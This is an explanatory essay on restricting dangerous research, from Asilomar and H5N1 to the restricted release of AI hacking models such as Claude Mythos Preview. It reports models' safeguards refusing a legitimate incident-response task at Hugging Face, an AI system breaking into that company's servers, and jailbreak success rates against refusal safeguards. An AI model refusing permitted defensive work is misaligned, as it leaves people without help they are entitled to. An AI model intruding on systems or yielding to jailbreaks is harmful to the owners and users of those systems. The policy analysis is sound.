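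In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss tumour viruses. Some evidence on SV40 already existed, because batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained the virus in the late 1950s. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later dispute, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the available records on several million vaccinated people showed no change in cancer rates. But a larger study was clearly still needed.

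The same year, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that bacteria could copy spliced DNA, using a technique that many other laboratories could soon adopt. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven American scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists also asked NIH to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that the risk was only potential and that they had few experimental data.

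Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it is poor evidence about whether a long ban leads to a sudden jump afterwards.

### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 scientists came to the second Asilomar meeting in February 1975. Berg chose the final list of guests, some 60 of whom came from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

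The scientists knew much less about epidemics than about genes. When one panel proposed detailed restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemic disease. The members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen to a scientist whose experiment infected somebody. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the participants' resolve to reach an agreement themselves.

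The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and the participants had until noon to accept it. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

The main principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The paper sorted experiments into four levels and listed some that nobody should do yet.

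| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Ordinary hospital laboratory practice |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps germs inside; weakened bacteria |
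| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria tested for their inability to spread |
| Too high for existing laboratories | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Defer the experiment |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Air locks and filters fail when people make mistakes, but a bacterium that needs nutrients found only in a laboratory should die if it escapes. NIH later defined a grade of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could develop weakened bacteria before doing the experiments that worried them, and participants agreed to share improved strains freely.

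The NIH guidelines of 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged. The guidelines applied to researchers with NIH money, who did the vast majority of the work, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. Some local governments also got involved. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council asked Harvard and MIT to halt their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied them. The board's members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they let the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

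### Testing the hazard

Scientists learned a good deal about the risk by consulting specialists in infection. In June 1977, experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. An Asilomar panel had made similar calculations two years earlier, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them.

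NIH also paid for direct tests. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported plans for "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses in a maximum-containment laboratory. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, two NIH virologists, led the best-known of these and published the results in 1979. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice but is not known to harm people, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Infected mice make antibodies, so blood tests could show whether the virus had escaped from the bacteria.

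Mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations of the spliced DNA caused infections when the researchers injected them, but far less efficiently than the natural virus. Most scientists found these results reassuring. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* that December, arguing that the experiments had not covered all the risks. Other NIH-funded research found that weakened *E. coli* survived in people at higher levels than its designers had predicted.

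NIH relaxed its rules before these arguments ended. It lowered most containment requirements in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared, and in September 1979 its advisory committee voted to broadly exempt experiments with K-12. By 1981 the rules had changed so much that federal monitoring had virtually disappeared, according to *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a chapter in a report to Congress. The chapter reported no known harm to health or the environment, but noted that NIH would have a conflict of interest if it regulated the research it existed to promote.

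Relaxing the rules turned out well. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. He thought the scientists who had seen no risk had been right. Fredrickson warns against judging the 1975 decision by this outcome, since nobody at Asilomar could have known it. The precautions took some money and time but were easy to undo. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credit government officials with accepting strict rules that could be loosened as knowledge grew.

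Asilomar therefore supports the idea that a small field can learn under containment, but it isn't an example of early deployment. The scientists delayed building something dangerous instead of hurrying to do it before their rivals, and much of what reassured them came from bacteriologists and from work with a mouse virus.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics objected at the time that scientists were deciding a public question by themselves. The activist group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Jonathan King, a member of the group at MIT, later complained that a researcher who did such experiments was in charge of drafting the NIH rules. He compared this to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts", Time reported.

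The meeting also left out biological weapons, genetic screening, changes to human genes, and the ecological effects of modified crops. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately kept ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly because they had only a few days and the applications still seemed remote. Leaving these questions out made agreement easier, but genetically modified food became one of the most contested uses of the technology, and Asilomar had done nothing to prepare people for that dispute.

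### H5N1: making the virus in order to prepare

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. Some virologists doubted that it could ever do so easily. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison then each created a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do.

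The case for these experiments closely resembles the argument for early deployment, with natural evolution in place of rival actors. If H5N1 was going to become contagious among people anyway, it seemed better for a few secure laboratories to find out first which genetic changes would make it so. Health agencies could then watch for those changes in wild viruses, cull infected poultry sooner, and start work on vaccines. A demonstration would also persuade governments to take the threat seriously.

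In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the two teams publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits, though 6 of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before publishing. Both papers came out in full that year, so any advantage from knowing the results first was gone before the pause ended.

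### Did the benefits come?

Researchers discovered through the experiments that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Laboratories also learned of some genetic changes to look for as warning signs in new samples. But a change that matters in one strain may not matter in another. Critics writing in Scientific American explained that its effect depends on the rest of the virus in ways scientists have barely begun to understand. They added that risk prediction had never identified a flu strain as dangerous before it caused a pandemic.

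Ferrets are also imperfect stand-ins for humans. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared how well flu strains spread in ferrets and in people. It found that ferret results helped predict human transmission, but the small number of animals in a typical experiment left a lot of uncertainty.

A better test came in 2024, when H5N1 spread among dairy cattle in the United States and infected dozens of people. Scientists checked the viruses for known signs of adaptation to mammals. They had learned these signs from many kinds of research, including laboratory work and studies of natural infections, so the ferret experiments deserve only part of the credit. The larger problem was that farms were slow to test their animals and officials were slow to share genetic data, which made knowing the signs much less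 useful.

The benefit for vaccines is harder to find. Manufacturers prepare H5 vaccines mainly by matching them to viruses already circulating in animals or people. The two teams found evidence that existing drugs or vaccines should work against their strains, which was reassuring but did not produce a new vaccine. By the end of 2025, H5N1 had not caused a human pandemic, so the claim that early knowledge would speed up the response to one remained untested.

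### Two estimates of the risk

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, wanted numbers instead of general assurances. In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens* (2014), they called for a halt to this research until someone had done a quantitative, objective and credible risk assessment, and they offered a first calculation.

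American laboratories at biosafety level 3, a high level of containment, had reported four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. In published models, an infection with a contagious flu virus had an estimated 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading worldwide. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

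Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that his laboratory's risk should not be judged by that of average laboratories. None of the four American laboratory infections involved a virus. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1, did all their experiments in closed cabinets and isolators, and worked in pairs when handling animals. After allowing for these precautions, he estimated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

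| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories considered | American laboratories at biosafety level 3 | His own, with its extra precautions |
| Accidental infections | 0.2 percent a year | Much rarer, since no American infection involved a virus |
| Chance that one infection spreads worldwide | 5–60 percent | Much lower, because of vaccination, drugs and isolation |
| Expected time between pandemics, for one laboratory | About 1,000–10,000 years | More than 33 billion years |

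The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier was right that his laboratory was probably safer than average. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that a record of no infections doesn't prove the risk is zero. A standard rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 3 divided by the number of years observed, which for 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15 percent, almost as high as their original figure. They also noted accidental infections at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and said that laboratories usually underreport such accidents.

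Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic every 33 billion years also implies a risk lower than any reasonable estimate of the chance that his calculation is wrong. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he missed something important, and that the true risk is one pandemic every 1,000 years, would produce a pandemic about once in a billion years, 33 times as often as he estimated. Several precautions can also fail together, for example if a tired worker makes a mistake and then hides it.

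Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, but it is also an estimate, because it applies accident rates for other microbes to a virus that people would handle with special care. The number of deaths is even less certain. If a pandemic infected a quarter of the world and killed 1 percent of those people, about 20 million would die. At the death rate among confirmed H5N1 cases, the toll would be over a billion, but a strain that spreads easily might be much milder. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died from it.

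Even at the low end, a one in 10,000 chance of 20 million deaths means an average of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The experiments would have to save at least that many lives to be worthwhile. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester counted at least 42 working with potential pandemic viruses. If each has a 0.3 percent chance of a release every year, the chance of at least one release within 13 years is 80 percent, though most releases would not start a pandemic.

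### From the funding pause to the 2025 order

In the summer of 2014, American government agencies disclosed several laboratory accidents, including one in March in which staff shipped a sample of a milder flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. People call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless work.

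The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. Supporters argued that the research was necessary to prepare for fast-changing viruses, while Lipsitch thought it could accidentally start a pandemic, according to the Harvard Chan School (2018). In the first years of the new system, the government reviewed only a handful of projects and approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

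A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. Officials did not issue the replacement by the September deadline.

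Deciding which experiments the order covered proved hard. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The order also worked mainly through federal funding, as the 2014 pause had, so it had little direct force over privately funded laboratories. It directed officials to propose a way to cover those laboratories.

### Mirror life: asking nobody to build it

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but by the early 2020s several laboratories were working on the molecules it would need.

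In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against going further. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself. Her co-authors included immunologists, ecologists, and Inglesby. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would require a large investment to create.

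Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants, with no obvious way to remove it.

The authors considered whether to build a mirror organism under strict containment to study it, but saw little to gain. The most promising uses of mirror biology, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, need only mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Scientists can also study how immune systems respond to these molecules. Building the organism would reveal how to do it, and someone else could then build one without the safeguards. Weakened strains of the Asilomar type did not satisfy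 the authors either, because their safeguards might fail or somebody might deliberately remove them.

Biologists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Much of that evidence would have to come from indirect studies, which could leave important questions open. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky had seen the same problem at Asilomar. Fredrickson quotes him asking how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and "taking a minimum of risk".

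Some scientists think the warning goes too far. Some doubt that a mirror bacterium could feed itself well enough outside a laboratory to compete with ordinary bacteria. Others worry more that the warning will hinder useful research. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still a long way off and that fear of them should not stop work on the molecules.

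The dispute is therefore partly about where research should stop. A ban on the finished organism would affect almost nobody today, but it might come too late if scientists had already completed all the difficult steps. An earlier limit would be safer but would block more research into medicines. Scientists discussed possible limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. At the end of that year there was still no binding international ban.

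### Why the same answer did not fit all three

| | Recombinant DNA | Contagious H5N1 | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the first group holds back | Other laboratories can soon do it | The virus may evolve naturally | Probably nobody can do it for years |
| Containment | Good enough, and most experiments turned out to be harmless | Disputed, and one escape could cause a pandemic | The authors did not trust any method enough |
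| Safer ways to learn | Weakened bacteria and a mouse virus | Parts of the virus, and natural strains | Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce |
| Agreement | Nearly universal for the first few years | A year's pause, then continuing dispute | Wide support for a ban, but not on where it should begin |

Containment doesn't have to be perfect if an escape would do limited damage. After 1975, researchers could start with the safest experiments and relax the rules as they gained experience. They have much less room to do this with contagious H5N1, because the first serious accident could kill millions of people. They would also learn little about the risk from many years without an escape, since one is supposed to happen only once in thousands of years.

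Safer substitutes weaken the case for making the dangerous organism, but researchers can't always use them to answer the same question. Polyoma virus worked well because it infects mice and is safe enough for people to handle. Researchers can study parts of a flu virus without making one that spreads, but this won't show directly whether the whole virus can travel through the air. The H5N1 experiments gave a clear answer for ferrets, though it didn't lead to an equally clear improvement in surveillance or vaccines.

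Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could resolve the disputes of 2004, such as those over stem cells and modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had raised the alarm themselves and reached a decision before a permanent opposition formed. The later disputes involved commercial interests and deep religious or ethical disagreements, which a meeting of experts could not settle. Mirror life looks more like the 1975 case, since the warning came from scientists in the field and no industry yet depends on building mirror organisms.

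Recombinant DNA soon attracted commercial interest. In April 1976, fourteen months after the Asilomar meeting, Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique. Talbot reports that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA during 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Many companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily, but no national law required them to.

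## What has restricted release of dangerous AI models taught?

Unlike the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria, Anthropic had already built what it was warning about when it announced, on April 7, 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into computers to sell to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before criminals or hostile governments had anything similar.

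Glasswing is the closest real test of the argument for early deployment, because few actors had the model, their lead was expected to be temporary, and results were published. But it tests restricted release more than faster development. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. The results can therefore show what defenders do with a head start, but not whether anyone should build such a model sooner to create one.

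### Who received Mythos Preview, and why

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

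Anthropic expected other developers to have such models soon, and it doubted that all of them would be careful. It also didn't trust any safeguards it had to stop customers from misusing the model, so it planned to test new ones on a weaker model first. Meanwhile, it gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

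The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was unusually capable at cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

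### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By May 22, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

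Open-source software was harder. Anyone can read and reuse this code, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Far fewer of the serious ones got as far as a patch:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6 percent) |
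| Real and serious among those checked | 1,094 (62.4 percent) |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model found possible flaws easily, but everything afterwards took people's time. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it, and users have to install it. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

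Anthropic also gave two less worrying reasons for the low number of patches. People who find flaws usually wait 90 days before publishing them, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. If time was the main problem, the figures should have improved greatly by autumn.

### The figures in November

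Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
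| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, so the early figure was low partly because maintainers had had little time. But the number without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At the average patching rate since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the reports will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates. But more flaws were waiting to be reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers, partly for lack of capacity.

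The strongest criticism of these results comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had found a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, which may explain some of the difference. Even the dashboard's November figure is less than 2 percent of the candidates.

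Garrity also notes that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because a successful programme would produce the same result by getting flaws fixed before attackers noticed them. His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, while maintainers called only 51.3 percent serious.

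In October Anthropic changed its approach with OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. By then it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the service also sends maintainers reports that no person has reviewed. This removes the queue at Anthropic by moving the review work to the maintainers.

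By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He confirmed six, all of low severity, and found that 19 described no vulnerability (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's outside reviewers had accepted 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they count any real bug, including some that a maintainer has no reason to fix. Curl is also an unusually hard test because people had already searched it thoroughly with other AI tools.

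Companies fixing their own code didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, and they made much faster progress. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. They made these repairs with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so they didn't need Mythos Preview.

### What the restricted model added

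In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI tried to work out how much of the progress came from Mythos Preview itself, and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

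The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. A group of 21 notable organisations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In an early trial on curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to take its data on trust.

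Defenders mainly need to find flaws, which public models could already do well. Attackers also need to exploit them, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at this than earlier models. Releasing it to the public would therefore have added more to the danger than its restricted release added to the defence. However, the ability to write exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. Since people's time was the scarce resource, this may have been the model's most useful contribution to defence.

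### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic estimated in April that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, almost as often as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale (Willison, 2026), although OpenAI strictly limited what the public could do with it.

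That comparison made the head start look shorter than it was. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the Glasswing partners had a stronger one. AISI later received a newer version and reported that it also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had done so. Epoch estimated that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, which puts it roughly four months behind the version defenders were using.

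| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 nearly matches the early Mythos Preview | 3 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases a comparable model to the public, with safeguards | 9 |
| July 27 | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3 | 16 |
| December 1 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have broken into its hardest simulated network | 34 |

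Anthropic ended part of the restriction itself. On May 22 it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that questions about hacking or biology went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while approved users could use Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) noted that Anthropic had initially judged the model too dangerous to release. Outsiders could not easily tell how much the timing depended on better safeguards and how much on competition.

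Safeguards like these don't protect anyone from an open-weight model, since its users can remove them. In July AISI found that open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on a set of hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not show how soon open-weight models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Even so, it thought defenders had only "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

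British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3 in a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's score was close to Opus 4.6's and below the 22 steps that Mythos Preview had averaged in April. The later steps are harder, so the remaining gap was larger than the step counts suggest. By this measure, more than three months had passed and the public still could not download a Mythos-level model.

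By December, the closed models were far beyond anything AISI had seen in April. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes Zero Energy, a network that AISI spent five months building. It followed many good security practices, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. They had also mistakenly given the models some extra access, and again nobody was defending the network.

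This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use the head start to fix weak defenses. A company that spent the eight months after April bringing a weak network up to a good standard would have ended up with something like Zero Energy, much safer from ordinary criminals and older models but perhaps not from the newest ones. Most of the reported open-source flaws also still had no patch.

Attackers don't need to find new flaws if people are slow to patch old ones. Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Each published patch can therefore help attackers until all users have installed it.

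### How OpenAI restricted its models

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview entirely. OpenAI usually sold its models to everyone and restricted what most customers could do with them. Its security programme, Daybreak, began in June 2026 with a model for security work, a tool for finding and fixing flaws, and a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes how OpenAI divided access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommended to most defenders, offered general models with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red offered models that OpenAI had trained specifically for security research.

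The two tiers differed greatly in what they allowed. On a set of requests from security work, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 percent of the time, the Blue version 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, 95 percent. For these requests, which probably included some of the riskier ones, defenders in the Blue tier were hardly better off than the public.

OpenAI was even more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the first model OpenAI had planned to release that reached the "critical" level for hacking under its own safety policy, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws without human help under the right conditions. OpenAI at first gave only a small group access to all of the model's hacking functions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that this group included the US government and organisations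 that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue after watching how this group used the model.

For everyone else, safety depended on the model refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that in tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those that seem risky.

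Anthropic's system became more like OpenAI's. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Forlini also reported that OpenAI saw defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, so companies now have commercial as well as safety reasons to decide who gets which functions.

### The defenders who were left out

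Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks these restrictions mostly hurt defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers have little reason to use closed models, where a company can watch and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, strip out its safety training and train it further for hacking. He expects defenders to gain more than attackers if everyone gets the best tools, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He wants companies to sell closed models widely, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, partly so that the world does not come to depend on Chinese ones.

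An incident that July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports him. An AI system broke into the company's servers, and the security team wanted to use commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This required showing the models real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) uses the case to argue for quicker access for defenders. He works for a company that sells military software and says the company has a commercial interest in the rules.

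Ondrejka also concedes the main opposing point, that the safeguards couldn't tell defenders from attackers because reconstructing an exploit takes the same skill as building it. Checking customers' identities helps, but intruders steal passwords. Epoch adds that if Mythos-level abilities were widely available, people would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks, and the Glasswing figures give little reason to expect faster patching.

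Saxe's best evidence was that the crisis had not come. Criminals were using AI to write phishing emails and scout targets, but they had not transformed their methods. However, he wrote this on July 1, before the results for Astra, and the strongest hacking models had been restricted for most of their existence. The absence of a crisis may therefore partly show that restriction worked. His argument is strongest for companies that can repair their own code, as the users of Claude Security did. For open-source projects, a wider release would mostly have meant more people sending reports to the same few maintainers.

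Those maintainers complain instead about their workload, and many were already overloaded before Glasswing began. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that Stenberg had closed curl's bug bounty programme because fewer than 5 percent of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He began accepting reports again a month later but no longer paid for them. Glasswing's reports were much better, but they still took time to read.

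Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free model use as it gave in donations, so most of its support went to the part of the work that AI had already made cheap. Its $4 million in donations, divided equally among the 680 open-source projects that had received its reports by November, would come to less than $6,000 each.

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that overworked maintainers need access to strong models, since AI can help them with the flood of bug reports. A reader of Schneier's post passed on a simpler suggestion, to send a patch with every report. Either would save some effort, though a person who knows the software would still have to decide whether a change is safe. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, called for more support for the organisations that already look after open-source security. It also called on AI companies to publish more data about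 their experiments on other people's code.

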